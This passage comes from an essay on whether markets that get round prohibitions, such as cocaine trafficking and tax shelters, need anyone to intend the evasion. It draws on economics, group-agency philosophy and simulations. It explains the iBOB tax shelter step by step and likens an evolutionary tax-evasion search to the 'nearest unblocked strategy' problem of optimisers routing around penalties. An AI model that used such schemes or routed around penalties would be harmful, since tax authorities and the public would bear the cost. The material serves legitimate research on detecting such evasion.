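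Alchian is more sceptical about the other addition, trial and error. It leads someone to the best option only if he can tell whether each trial was an improvement and never has to accept a worse result on the way to a better one. A nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks can climb to the top of one rock, but it may have to go down again to reach the top of the mound. If conditions are also changing, a firm cannot compare its position today with yesterday's, and it either survives its trial or does not. The market as a whole arrives at what works through what Alchian calls a "blanketing shotgun process", in which many firms try many things at once.

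Selection need not find the best available option. Garcia Gojon imagines two firms that each choose at random among nine combinations of inputs and outputs. A firm that loses money is replaced by one that also chooses at random, while a firm that at least breaks even repeats its choice. Both firms start with the most profitable arrangement in one case out of nine, and this rises to only about one in six, however many replacements follow. They usually settle on a tolerable arrangement and keep it. The example is tiny, but the same applies to smuggling. A route that has taken over the traffic has proved good enough, but a better one may go unused because nobody has tried it.

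### Random buyers

Gary Becker, another economist, extended the argument to consumers in "Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory" (1962). Unlike Alchian's failed firms, his consumers all stay in the market, but their limited incomes make them buy less of a good, on average, when its price rises. Suppose each of many households has $100 to spend on two goods that both cost $1 a unit, and picks at random among all the ways of spending the whole sum. Some buy 100 units of the first good and some buy none, and the average is 50. If the price of that good doubles, no household can buy more than 50 units, and the average falls to 25. This is partly because the households have become poorer, but the average would fall even if they were compensated. With an extra $50 each, they could still afford 50 units of each good at the new prices, but they could buy at most 75 units of the first, and the average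 would be 37.5.

The sixfold rise in pilots' fees on the air bridge, from $30,000 to $180,000, would have had a similar effect. If traffickers had each divided $900,000 at random between flights and boats, they would have bought an average of 15 flights each at the old fee and 2.5 at the new one. Flights would have fallen by five sixths without any trafficker deciding that flying had become too expensive.

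But the fee had to rise first. Israel Kirzner, an economist of the Austrian school, raised this kind of objection to Becker in the same year. He argued that prices adjust because people learn from disappointment. A buyer who went home with nothing offers more the next day, and a seller with unsold goods asks for less. People who choose at random have no reason to do either, so Becker can explain how buyers respond to a price but not how the market arrives at one. On the air bridge, pilots presumably charged more because they knew they might be shot down, and the random traffickers in the example only pass on the effect of that knowledge. Laboratory markets with random traders test how much learning price adjustment requires.

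### Penrose on motives and entry

Edith Penrose published the best-known criticism of Alchian in 1952. She objected that analogies with biology leave out motives. Liberty Matters (2017) quotes her charge that they suggest explanations "that do not depend upon the conscious willed decisions of human beings". She thought that treating innovations as chance mutations left them unexplained, and that they were easier to understand as the result of people trying to do something. Her argument is convincing for a tax shelter with several interlocking transactions, but less so for a smuggler's choice between two rivers.

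According to Levallois's *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, she also feared that such analogies would make the growth of firms seem inevitable and distract attention from ethics and public policy. A banker could similarly deflect scrutiny by describing his latest product as the market's natural response to regulation. This is a reason to use the selection-based account carefully, but it does not bear on whether the account is true.

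Penrose also argued that competition presupposes the pursuit of profit. Passages from her paper in *Economics and Biology* (2020) give her reasoning. Darwin inferred the struggle for existence from two facts, that organisms tend to multiply geometrically and that the numbers of each species stay roughly constant. More are born than can live, so some must fail. Firms do not reproduce, so economics instead explains the steady arrival of new competitors by assuming that businessmen want to make money. If men act randomly, she wrote, "we cannot explain competition". Garcia Gojon reports that in a rejoinder the following year, she objected that Alchian's argument needed intense competition and that he had simply assumed it.

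This is a good objection to any model in which firms eliminate one another. It has less force against the Chicago example, where the travellers do not compete and each runs out of petrol however many others are on the road. Enforcement can work the same way. An air force that shoots down planes on the direct route removes them whether there are ten traffickers or a thousand, so this kind of selection does not need a surplus of entrants. Penrose's argument matters more afterwards, when someone has to replace the operators who have gone.

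Alchian replied in 1953 that his theory "stands independently of the biological analogy" (quoted in Levallois). He said that an early draft had contained no biology and that readers had urged him to add it. Penrose answered by quoting Alchian's original article, where he had written that the approach embodied the principles of biological evolution and natural selection. Alchian's argument is stronger, since the example of the travellers and their petrol does not depend on biology. But removing the analogy does not answer the question about entry, which concerns firms directly.

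Penrose and Alchian also disagreed about prediction. Penrose had argued that if economists could know which firms would survive, they would in effect know how to make a profit. Alchian answered, in Garcia Gojon's account, that knowing the conditions for survival is different from knowing how to meet them in a particular case. An analyst may be sure that smugglers with a friend in the port authority will outlast the others, but a smuggler who agrees may still have no such friend. This distinction is a weaker answer to Penrose when the condition is easy to meet, such as taking another road, because anyone who learns the condition can act on it.

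The economist Geoffrey Hodgson and the management theorist Thorbjørn Knudsen later argued that selection and intention are compatible. On their view, the Darwinian principles of variation, inheritance and selection can apply to a population of people who plan. Plans are one source of variety among practices, and planned practices can still succeed or fail. Intentions also have causes, which a full explanation should include. Penrose seems to have moved toward this view. Levallois reports that late in life she told Hodgson she had revised her opinion and no longer took human deliberation for granted. Even if selection and intention are compatible, however, that does not show how much each contributed to a particular change.

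### Splitting a change into two parts

George Price, an American who took up evolutionary theory in London, published an equation in 1970 that divides a change in a population into two parts. It applies to smugglers as well as to genes:

change in mean trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is a trait of each smuggler at the start, such as the route he uses. If z is 1 for route B and 0 for route A, the mean of z is B's share of the smugglers. Each smuggler has w successors in the later population. In the simplest case his only possible successor is himself, so w is 1 if he is still in business and 0 if he is not, and the mean of w, written w̄, is the proportion who survive. Δz is a successor's trait minus the original smuggler's. E is the average over everyone present at the start, and Cov(w, z), the covariance, is the average of wz minus the product of the averages of w and z. The covariance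 is positive if users of B survive more often than users of A.

The equation follows from the definitions. The later mean is the average trait of the survivors, E(w(z + Δz))/w̄. Subtracting the original mean and separating the terms gives the two parts. The equation therefore holds for any such population and cannot be evidence for either account of evasion.

In an invented example, 90 of 100 smugglers use route A and 10 use route B. A crackdown leaves 20 percent of the A users and 90 percent of the B users in business. Then half of the surviving A users switch to B.

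| Stage | Users of A | Users of B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crackdown | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| After the losses | 18 | 9 | 33.3% |
| After the switch | 9 | 18 | 66.7% |

Since 27 of the 100 survive, w̄ is 0.27. Nine of the original hundred used B and survived, so the average of w times z is 0.09. The covariance is 0.09 − 0.27 × 0.10 = 0.063, and dividing by 0.27 gives 0.233, so selection accounts for 23.3 percentage points of the rise in B's share. Another nine survived and moved from A to B, so E(wΔz) is also 0.09. Dividing by 0.27 gives 0.333, so change within survivors accounts for the other 33.3 points. Together they raise B's share by 56.7 points, from 10 to 66.7 percent.

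The second term can also cancel the first, which is the difficulty about persistence. Suppose the 27 survivors each draw lots again, with a 10 percent chance of B, instead of keeping or improving their routes. On average, B's share falls back to 10 percent. Selection still contributes 23.3 points, but change within survivors now contributes minus 23.3.

The second term covers every change that survivors make, for whatever reason, so it cannot safely be read as the contribution of the aggregated-intention account. One of the nine who switched may have studied the patrols, while another may have copied a prosperous cousin without knowing why he prospered. The equation gives the same 33.3 points whether all nine were strategists or all nine were blind copyists. The first term also cannot safely be read as the contribution of the selection-based account.

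The first term can include foresight. Suppose that 40 of the A users hear about the crackdown beforehand and move to B, so that each route has 50 users when it begins. At the same survival rates, 10 remain on A and 45 on B, and B's share is 81.8 percent. A researcher who first counts users after the warning will see B's share rise from 50 to 81.8 percent and attribute all 31.8 points to selection, although 40 of the 50 people on B moved there to avoid the crackdown. If the first count comes before the warning, the total rise is 71.8 points, of which selection accounts for 6.4. The smugglers behaved the same way in both cases. Data on enforcement often start when the operation does, and smugglers who heard about it in advance may already have moved by then.

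### The missing smugglers

The figures so far are shares, and in the first example only 27 of the original 100 smugglers remain. If both survival rates had been half as high, at 10 percent for A users and 45 percent for B users, both terms of the equation would have been the same, but half as many smugglers would have remained. The share of smugglers using an open route can therefore rise while supply collapses. To restore the original supply, each of the 27 must carry about 3.7 times as much as before, 73 newcomers must join them, or some of both must happen.

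Neither the losses nor the switching explains why that would happen. Penrose's answer is the obvious one, that people want to make money. A shortage tends to raise the price, which makes it worth buying a second boat or entering the trade. The version of the equation where each smuggler can only be his own successor has no place for newcomers, but one could count each newcomer as a successor of the smuggler he learned from. If 73 newcomers all learned from B users after the losses, and nobody else switched, there would be 82 smugglers on B and 18 on A. The equation would then attribute the entire rise of 72 points to selection, even if every newcomer had compared the two routes and chosen his teacher accordingly.

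People can also want to make money without intending to get round a rule. A bank that expands because deposits are profitable may have no view about the regulation that drove out its competitors. People who enter the cocaine trade almost certainly know it is illegal, so they do intend to break the ban. But they may know nothing about the latest crackdown, and smuggle by river because the man who hired them owns a boat.

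## Whether the market as a whole is an agent

A boatman who knows nothing about the latest crackdown and a pilot who has studied the radar both help to restore the supply of cocaine. People often describe the combined result as though one person had caused it, saying that the trade has adapted or that the market has found a way round the crackdown. If that were literally true, the market would be a planner, and its evasion would not be mindless even in the weakest sense.

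The participants' intentions do not by themselves make the market a planner. Each trafficker intends to deliver his own load. He need not want anyone else's to arrive, and he may be pleased when the navy stops a rival, since a shortage raises the price. A thousand such intentions may keep cocaine flowing, even though none of those intentions is to maintain the overall supply. Something else has to turn many people's aims into an aim of the group.

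### Pettit's account of group agents

Pettit has developed an influential account of what it takes to be an agent, much of it with the philosopher Christian List. In *Five elements of group agency* (2023), he describes an agent as a system that reliably pursues its goals according to representations it forms of its surroundings, and adjusts its behaviour as those surroundings change. A sunflower turns towards the sun, but it does not qualify because it responds to little besides the sun's angle. A simple robot that sets fallen bottles and glasses upright does qualify, because its sensors register the size and position of each object and this information guides its wheels and levers.

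People can act together without forming such a system. In Pettit's example, strangers on a beach see a child in danger in the water and form a human chain to reach it. They share a goal and a plan, but their organisation doesn't determine what they would have done as a group if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. A company or a church has procedures for deciding such questions, "a plan, as it were, for making plans". Pettit therefore expects a group agent to keep its goals and its way of updating its beliefs when members come and go, and to be able to pursue those goals across a significant range of situations.

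A case like those List and Pettit discuss shows why the procedures matter. Three partners in a law firm vote on whether a tax scheme is lawful, whether clients would buy it, and whether to sell it. They agree that the firm should sell it if and only if it is lawful and clients would buy it. One partner thinks both conditions are met and votes to sell. The second thinks it is lawful but that clients wouldn't buy it, the third thinks the reverse, and both vote against selling. By two votes to one on each question, the firm holds that the scheme is lawful, that clients would buy it, and that the firm should not sell it. The partners can avoid the contradiction by letting their votes on the two conditions decide, but the firm will then sell a scheme that most of them voted against selling.

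The firm's attitudes are thus not just the sum of its partners' attitudes, although they depend entirely on what the partners do. List, in *Group agency and social ontology*, summarises the position as holding that good social science often has to ascribe intentional states to groups, but that group agency has "individualistic" foundations. This is controversial even for organised groups, and Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, asks whether their agency is just a fiction. List and Pettit's account also does not cover everything that people talk about as an agent. Pettit denies that the bond market is a group agent, even though commentators speak freely of what it wants.

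### A market that recovers from every block

The cocaine trade is a harder case because it seems to pass both of Pettit's tests. Traffickers found other routes after the air bridge closed and again after the strikes on speedboats began, and newcomers continued the business after the Cali leaders were arrested. The strangers on the beach fail Pettit's test because nothing determines what they would do in other situations. But we can predict with some confidence that if a navy closed the rivers, traffickers would find another way to deliver most of the cocaine.

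Pettit cannot show that the market is not an agent just by arguing that it has no leader, membership or meetings and so lacks organisation. He counts ant colonies and beehives as group agents, though no ant or bee directs them. He treats people differently because insects make their contributions more or less mechanically, whereas a person's contribution is his own action, for which others can hold him responsible. In his view, people form a group agent only if they acquiesce in the parts that its organisation gives them and accept the right of others to play theirs.

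This excludes competing traffickers, who give one another no such right and may inform on a rival. But it is not clear why the condition should apply to people and not to bees. A trafficker can be responsible for his voyage while the voyage also serves some larger system he has never considered. Pettit also relaxes the condition so that some traffickers partly meet it. A member may contribute knowingly without wanting the result, as a climber knowingly risks his health, and many traffickers know their loads help keep the United States supplied.

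Prices also give the market some degree of representation. When pilots' fees rose sixfold, a trafficker who had never heard of the radar still had a reason to use a boat. The fee varied with the danger and guided behaviour, rather like a sensor reading. But it would also have risen if pilots had become scarce for another reason, and the trafficker could have responded without knowing the cause. A price can therefore show that flying has become expensive without representing a prohibition. Some participants do represent the prohibition, but this supports only the claim that they intend to get round it.

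A better reason for denying that the market is an agent is that it has no goal. If American buyers switched to another drug, an organisation whose goal was to supply cocaine would cut its prices or subsidise its carriers, whereas traffickers would one by one start carrying something else. The market recovered after each crackdown while cocaine was still profitable, so the recoveries cannot show that its goal is to supply cocaine.

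If the goal were instead profit, competing traffickers would be bad at pursuing it together. Suppose each load costs $90,000 to deliver. If they send ten loads, each sells for $100,000 and the trade as a whole makes $100,000. If they send six, each sells for $150,000 and the trade makes $360,000. A single owner would not send ten. But anyone who adds a seventh load keeps the profit on it, while the others bear most of the fall in price, so competitors go on adding loads.

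A cartel that could hold its members to six loads would act on a goal that the competing traffickers do not have. It also fits a model that Pettit takes from Hobbes, in which the members authorise a spokesperson who assigns tasks and whose statements determine the group's goals and beliefs. A law firm qualifies as an agent more easily, because its partners can decide to replace a banned tax shelter and the decision will stand after one of them retires.

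### Rational traders without a rational market

A market can fail to have consistent preferences, like those of one sensible buyer, even when everyone in it is perfectly consistent. A market that did have them might still not have a goal of the kind a firm has.

Suppose two traffickers each have $360,000 to spend on transport. One, the flyer, wants six flights first and spends the rest on boat trips. The other, the sailor, wants six boat trips first and spends the rest on flights.

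| Prices | Flyer buys | Sailor buys | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight $60,000, boat trip $30,000 | 6 flights | 3 flights, 6 boat trips | 9 flights, 6 boat trips |
| Flight $30,000, boat trip $60,000 | 6 flights, 3 boat trips | 6 boat trips | 6 flights, 9 boat trips |

Each man has a simple and stable ranking of his options, but together the two men buy more of whichever kind of trip is more expensive. At the prices in the first row, they spend $720,000 on nine flights and six boat trips, although six flights and nine boat trips would have cost only $630,000. A single buyer who made that choice would presumably prefer the nine flights and six boat trips. At the prices in the second row, nine flights and six boat trips would cost only $630,000, but the men spend $720,000 on six flights and nine boat trips. No single buyer with constant preferences would make both choices.

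In the early 1970s the economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved a set of results about markets where people bring goods and trade them. At each set of prices p, the aggregate excess demand z(p) is what everyone wants to have, added up, minus what everyone brought. If everyone has ordinary well-behaved preferences, z(p) changes continuously with prices and does not change when all prices double. Its total value at the prevailing prices is also zero, because people pay for what they buy with what they sell. Debreu's version of the theorem states that, as long as no price is too close to zero, any function that satisfies these three conditions is the excess demand of some market with as many rational consumers as goods.

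The participants' rationality therefore barely constrains how the market as a whole responds to prices. Orderly behaviour in a market is also poor evidence that its members are rational, since the average purchases of Becker's random households respond to prices in an orderly way.

Macroeconomists have often ignored the gap by modelling all the consumers in an economy as one "representative" individual who maximises utility. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argues that this is unjustified and usually misleading, even if every real consumer maximises utility. Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, find that one agent could inherit the structure of a population's preferences only if everyone's utility were linear in what he receives, so that the hundredth load is worth as much to a trafficker as the first. Traits in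 which people differ, such as caution or impatience, would also have to enter as separate added terms. Few real populations are likely to meet these conditions.

None of this proves that a market cannot be an agent. The theorem shows only that each pattern of demand could arise in some possible market, and people with similar tastes and incomes may together behave much as one person would. Individual people also make inconsistent choices, and Pettit requires only that an agent be reliable in normal circumstances. But the theorem undercuts the inference that a market must pursue some aim sensibly because all its members pursue their own aims sensibly.

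### Markets that nobody can exploit

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. He argued that financial markets have no utility function in general, meaning no single consistent scale of value, because what a market will accept depends on which of its members hold the wealth. Markets are very hard to exploit, so this conflicts with some theorists' view that a system nobody can exploit must act as if it maximised a utility function. Those theorists reason from cases like that of someone who would pay to swap a pear for an apple, the apple for a plum and the plum for a pear, and who can therefore lose money indefinitely.

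*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, by his fellow researcher Nate Soares, combines Wentworth's public debate with Yudkowsky and a conversation Soares had with Wentworth the next morning, both in Soares's own words. In its example with two traders, Alice's utility is log₁₀ p + log₁₀₀ m and Bob's is log₁₀₀ p + log₁₀ m, where p and m are the trader's stocks of peppers and mushrooms. Alice thus gives peppers twice the weight of mushrooms, and Bob does the opposite. At a price of three peppers per mushroom, Alice is content to hold six times as many peppers as mushrooms, and Bob one and a half times as many. The dialogue mistakenly swaps these two ratios.

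Suppose Alice has 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, and Bob has almost nothing. An outsider offers 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. Accepting would raise Alice's utility from about 7.23 to 7.26, so the market accepts. Now suppose Bob is the rich one, with 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms. The market price is three peppers per mushroom, as it was before, but the same trade would lower Bob's utility from about 6.54 to 6.48, so the market refuses. The price alone is therefore not enough to predict whether the market will accept, although also knowing the number of peppers would be enough to tell these two cases apart.

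Enforcement can redistribute wealth in this way. If a crackdown ruins the traffickers who like flying and enriches those who own boats, the trade as a whole may later refuse an offer of cheap aircraft that it would once have accepted. Its preferences will seem to have changed, even though each trafficker's preferences are the same as before.

The reply in the dialogue is that the market might have preferences about who gets what rather than about total stocks. Wentworth objects that such a market would still pass up certain gains. Alice will veto a deal that takes one pepper from her and gives Bob two mushrooms, and Bob will veto a deal that gives Alice three peppers and takes two mushrooms from him. Together, the deals would give Alice two more peppers and leave Bob no worse off. According to Soares, sufficiently capable traders would accept both, and Alice would give Bob a pepper.

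This persuaded Wentworth, at least for highly intelligent traders. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell argue that the members of a market have an incentive to sign contracts that would turn it into a single utility maximiser. In their example, the two of them own a pizza together and each can veto a swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but Wentworth likes anchovy least and Lorell likes it most. Wentworth would therefore veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell would veto one from anchovy to pepperoni. Before any offers arrive, each agrees to give up that veto with some probability. They choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, but with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both prefer.

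The argument requires the traders to have similar beliefs about which offers will come, since otherwise they may find no probabilities that suit them both. It also requires enforceable contracts, and cocaine traffickers cannot sue each other for breach. They can enforce a bargain by violence or rely on family loyalty, but this is easiest within a single organisation. Traffickers who managed to make and keep enough of these bargains would have gone a long way towards forming a cartel. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that most economists deny that real markets have a representative agent. They infer that somebody could make money by arranging the missing contracts, but it is equally natural to infer that the contracts are hard to arrange.

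### Ascribing goals because it works

The philosopher Daniel Dennett set a lower standard for having goals. Taking what he called the intentional stance towards a system means treating it as rational, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. If this reliably predicts a wide range of the system's behaviour, on his view the system really has beliefs and desires, whatever is going on inside it. He was willing to count even a thermostat as a very simple case.

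A customs officer might reason that the trade wants to reach the United States, knows the direct route is closed, and will therefore try the coast. This reasoning is quick and often right, and it doesn't require her to know any traffickers. But treating the trade as an agent works badly for more detailed predictions. She would expect it to limit its output, as a profit-seeker would, and to buy less of whatever becomes more expensive, which the flyer and the sailor do not do. The market is at best an agent within a narrow range, where one can safely predict that it will keep delivering goods while they are profitable.

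The intentional stance works about as well on weeds. A farmer who treats blackgrass as an opponent looking for a way past his herbicide will rightly vary his methods. If useful prediction is enough for having goals, weeds have goals too, even though they have no minds. The stance's success is therefore no reason to prefer either the selection-based or the aggregated-intention account, because that success does not depend on how the behaviour arises.

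Writers on distributed cognition study how thinking can be spread across a group's members and their instruments, as when a ship's crew fixes its position by taking bearings, passing them on and plotting them on a chart. Bryce Huebner defends the idea that some collectives have minds, but warns against ascribing one when collective behaviour arises from simple rules that individuals follow. By this standard, a smuggling ring plausibly has cognition of its own if its lookouts report patrols to a dispatcher, who combines the reports and picks a route. Gossip and prices also spread information through the wider smuggling trade, but nobody combines it and acts on it for the trade as a whole.

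### What depends on the answer

If a market were a group agent in Pettit's sense, and had the power to bring about the overall pattern, it would be a planner. A government could then threaten it, bargain with it and hold it responsible. Pettit counts the ability to make and keep commitments as an element of group agency, and cartels differ from markets in this respect. The Cali leaders could have promised to give up a route and ordered their pilots to comply. Nobody can make that promise for all traffickers, and if half of them gave up the route, the higher price would attract others. So the evasion is unplanned, except where one organisation controls enough of the trade.

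If a market were a single utility maximiser, as Wentworth and Lorell envisage, it would evade a rule when evasion benefited its members on balance and obey the rule otherwise. It wouldn't need a goal that mentioned the rule. In Dennett's sense, a market can have goals even if its evasion is unplanned, intention-independent or, as with the weeds, mind-free. So two people could agree about everything that any trafficker thinks or does and still disagree about whether the cocaine trade is an agent.

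## Experiments and simulations without an intention to evade

Researchers can't rerun the cocaine trade with traffickers who don't know about the air force, but they can replace the participants in a market with programs whose every step they know, and see whether the pattern of evasion survives. They have to decide what goal each program has, if any, which options it can find by chance, and what makes one option last longer than another. A simulation is good evidence that evasion needs no intention only if these decisions don't reintroduce the intention to evade.

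### Random traders

The best-known experiment of this kind began in a course on computer trading at Carnegie Mellon University. The economist Shyam Sunder designed the course because he doubted the popular view that computer trading had caused the stock market crash of 1987. *The Importance of Structural Rationality* (Sunder 2022) describes a classroom market in which six buyers and six sellers, mostly business students, traded an unnamed good. Each seller knew only his own costs, and each buyer knew only what a unit was worth to her. They used a double auction, in which buyers and sellers can post prices at any time and a trade takes place when a bid meets an ask. The students did not know that supply and demand crossed between $82 and $86, but their prices soon settled in the low eighties.

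Next, the students wrote programs to trade in their place, and they asked Sunder to write one too. He and Dhananjay Gode wrote a single line of code that had each seller ask a random price between his cost and $200, and each buyer bid a random price between zero and her value. Twelve copies of this program captured about 99 percent of the possible gains from trade, the same as the students had. Sunder and Gode spent months looking for a bug that would explain this result. They found many, but none that changed it.

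Gode and Sunder (1993) compared human traders with two kinds of "zero-intelligence" program. The constrained kind could not post a price at which it would lose money, while the unconstrained kind could post any price in the allowed range. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) reports that Gode and Sunder tested all three kinds of trader under five patterns of supply and demand. Efficiency here means the traders' actual gains divided by the largest gains they could have made.

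| Traders | Choice of price | Efficiency | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business students | Their own judgment | Close to 99% | Settle quickly near equilibrium |
| Constrained programs | Random, but never at a loss | Close to 99% | Noisy, with some drift towards equilibrium |
| Unconstrained programs | Random from 1 to 200 | 90% or less | Do not settle |

An example from *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro, 2009) helps explain the difference. Buyers value five units at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and sellers can supply five units at costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The total gain is largest when the three highest-value buyers buy the three cheapest units, at 24 − 9 = 15. If traders ignore losses and exchange all five units, the total gain is only 30 − 25 = 5, regardless of who trades with whom.

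Forbidding losses is not enough to prevent this. The buyer at 10 could trade with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and so on down to 2 and 1. Nobody would lose money, but the total gain would still be only 5. The auction makes such a sequence unlikely, because only the highest bid and the lowest ask count at any moment. Among buyers who bid at random, one with a value of 10 bids 5 on average and one with a value of 2 bids 1, so the buyer with the higher value usually trades sooner. Mistakes also reduce the total gain only a little. If the buyer at 4 trades early and takes the cheapest unit, the others can still bring the total to 13.

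A market can allocate goods almost perfectly even when nobody in it calculates, remembers or learns. Gary Becker had already shown that limited incomes make demand respond to price even if consumers choose at random. Gode and Sunder added an auction in which traders acting at random produce the prices.

### How much purpose the programs had

Gode and Sunder called the ban on losses a budget constraint and treated it as part of the market's discipline, reasoning that a trader who couldn't settle his accounts would not be allowed to trade. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, reply that the ban describes the trader, who refuses any deal that would leave her worse off. A buyer who has brought $100 can pay all of it for something worth $60 to her without exceeding her budget. To enforce the ban as a rule of the market, the organisers would have to question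 each buyer about her values, search her for extra cash and confiscate it. Tubaro similarly argues that the constrained programs have more than zero intelligence, since they accept only improvements, although they do not look for the best one.

This criticism is persuasive. Sunder answers that a ban on losses is so weak that it is hardly distinguishable from a market's settlement rules. Over a long period he might be right, because people who keep trading at a loss run out of money, and selection of the kind Alchian described would then have the same effect as the constraint. But Gode and Sunder's simulation contained no bankruptcies. The programs avoided losses because Gode and Sunder programmed them to, and programs without that instruction did markedly worse.

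The claim about prices is weaker than the claim about efficiency. Gjerstad and Shachat measured how widely prices varied within a trading period. The median standard deviation was 8.53 with constrained random traders, 1.70 with people, and 1.74 with a program that estimated from recent trades how likely others were to accept each price and then chose the most profitable one. They ask whether anyone would say the price of wheat had converged if successive buyers on one morning paid $624, $371 and $736.

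Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, found that even the average price can differ a good deal from the equilibrium price unless supply and demand are roughly symmetrical. Cliff (2008), in *Market-Based Systems*, explains that random bids and asks can meet only where their ranges overlap, and that the average price depends on the shape of this overlap. Gode and Sunder had used markets in which the overlap was nearly symmetrical around the equilibrium price.

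Suppose six sellers each have one unit that cost them $50, and three buyers each value a unit at $150. Only three of the sellers can sell, so competition should push the price down to $50. But random traders can trade at any price between $50 and $150, so their average price will be above $50. A seller who has just seen another sell at $70 is as likely as before to ask $140.

Cliff and Bruten's remedy was a program whose traders learn a little. Each trader aims for some profit margin. A seller raises his margin when he sees a deal at a higher price than his own, and lowers it when he still has goods to sell and someone else makes a deal for less. In the example, the sellers without a buyer keep cutting their prices towards $50. The experiments show that Kirzner's objection to Becker was largely right about prices, but that goods can reach the right buyers with much less learning than he might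 have expected.

### Why random traders do not yet evade anything

Gode and Sunder later studied price ceilings, a rule that looks more like a prohibition. In laboratory markets, ceilings above the equilibrium price affected people's behaviour, although such ceilings should make no difference because nobody needs to charge that much. Economists supposed that the traders were changing their strategies in response. Ladley reports that random traders, which have no strategy to change, reproduced five of the seven effects. A ceiling cuts off the upper part of the range from which they draw their prices, so their bids and asks are lower on average.

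A rule can change what a market does simply by removing some options, and people who study enforcement could mistake the change for a deliberate response. It isn't circumvention, because traders can get round a rule only if it leaves some route uncovered. The random traders always obey the ceiling because the software never lets them post a forbidden price, and they have no other way to charge more.

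One could add such a route. Suppose a good costs the seller $80 and is worth $120 to the buyer, but a price ceiling of $60 means the seller can't trade without a loss. Suppose also that the seller can attach a worthless pencil to the sale and ask a random, uncapped price for it. Sooner or later a seller will ask $60 for the good and $40 for the pencil. The constrained programs will accept this package because neither side loses, and they will have evaded the ceiling without any information about it. But the programmer would have added the pencil to make this evasion possible.

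### Evolving a tax shelter

The routes were far less obvious in the STEALTH project (Simulating Tax Evasion and Law Through Heuristics). A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the research organisation MITRE built it to help tax authorities anticipate new schemes. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, explains the interest in partnerships with an estimate that taxpayers used them and similar entities to underreport more than $91 billion of income a year between 2006 and 2009.

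Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting tax evasion*, tested the system on a known tax shelter called iBOB, or Installment Sale Bogus Optional Basis. An asset's basis is roughly what its owner paid for it, and the taxable gain on a sale is the price minus the basis. A partnership pays no income tax. Its gains pass to its owners, each of whom has a share of the basis. When someone buys a stake in the partnership, the partnership may choose to adjust the buyer's share of the basis to the price he paid.

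In their example, Mr Jones owns 99 percent of a partnership, JonesCo, which owns 99 percent of another, NewCo, which owns a hotel worth $200. Jones's share of the hotel is worth about $198 and has a tax basis of $119, so a sale would give him a taxable gain of $79. Before the sale, a family trust he controls buys JonesCo's stake in NewCo with a promissory note for $198. The trust's share of the basis rises to $198. NewCo then sells the hotel to Mr Brown for $200, and Jones has no gain to report. Tax on the note would fall due only as the trust paid it off, and the trust never pays. Each transaction looks lawful when an auditor examines it separately.

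STEALTH stores a scheme as a list of whole numbers. A grammar, which is a set of rules for building valid expressions, turns the list into transactions. Each transaction names two parties and the two assets they exchange. To choose each party, the program divides the next number by five and uses the remainder to pick from Brown, NewCo, Jones, JonesCo and the family trust, counting from zero. For example, 11 leaves a remainder of 1, which selects NewCo. Further numbers choose the assets. The program then checks that each party owns what it is giving away, carries out the exchange and calculates the tax.

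The program makes new schemes from old ones by mutation and recombination. Each number in a list has a one in ten chance of changing, and the program often splices two lists together. If 11 becomes 12, Jones takes NewCo's place and the rest of the scheme may stay the same. Variation can therefore produce schemes similar to an existing one, which Alchian's travellers did not do when they chose roads at random. But some choices use more numbers than others, so one mutation can change how the program reads everything after it.

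The program scores each scheme with the formula

fitness = d(1 − s)

where d is the deductible loss that the scheme creates and s is an audit score, which stands for the risk of an audit. To calculate s, STEALTH uses a sheet that gives points to suspicious features, such as a deal between two related entities, and adds up the points for every time such a feature occurs. The points on a sheet must sum to one, because auditors have limited resources and cannot treat everything as highly suspicious. A scheme with a loss of 80 and an audit score of 0.25 has a fitness of 60. A variant with a loss of 70 that no auditor would notice has a fitness of 70 and will tend to leave more copies.

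This is close to Yudkowsky's account of the nearest unblocked strategy, with the audit score as the penalty. *Modeling tax evasion with genetic algorithms* (Warner, Wijesinghe and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier model that also searched for schemes that saved the most tax at the lowest expected penalty. In STEALTH, the audit sheets evolve as well. A sheet's fitness is the same formula with a minus sign, so the sheets that spread put their points on the features of successful schemes.

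### What STEALTH found and what its designers supplied

Hemberg and colleagues ran three main experiments, each with 100 runs. Each run had 100 schemes and 100 audit sheets and lasted 100 generations. In the first experiment, they deliberately left out the audit points that could detect iBOB. Schemes with other suspicious features, such as a direct swap of the hotel for a promissory note, tended to spread first. The audit sheets then shifted their points towards those features, and the schemes lost their advantage. In 34 percent of the runs, iBOB appeared and took over. Hemberg and colleagues expect that most runs would have reached it with more time, though some runs got stuck on a scheme the auditors had already caught.

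In the second experiment, the sheets could also give points to iBOB. This made every profitable scheme detectable, and iBOB did not spread. In the third experiment, each sheet had to give zero points to one of its four features, so there was always a blind spot somewhere. The schemes moved into it, the auditors slowly followed, and the schemes moved again. The designers had introduced the blind spot to produce such a cycle, so the result shows that the mechanism works as they thought, but not that real auditors and tax lawyers go through the same cycle.

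The first experiment is the most informative about intention. Its schemes are lists of numbers, which cannot know about the auditors or want to save tax, yet the population moved from blocked schemes to an unblocked one. The program is unlikely to have found that scheme just by trying everything. The grammar offers five choices for each party and ten for each asset, counting different amounts of money separately. That makes 5 × 5 × 10 × 10 = 2,500 forms of a single transaction and 6.25 million ordered pairs, most of them useless, while a run tests at most about 10,000 schemes. Some schemes contain more than two transactions and so have more chances to include the right pair, but blind luck would probably still have found iBOB much less often than one time in three.

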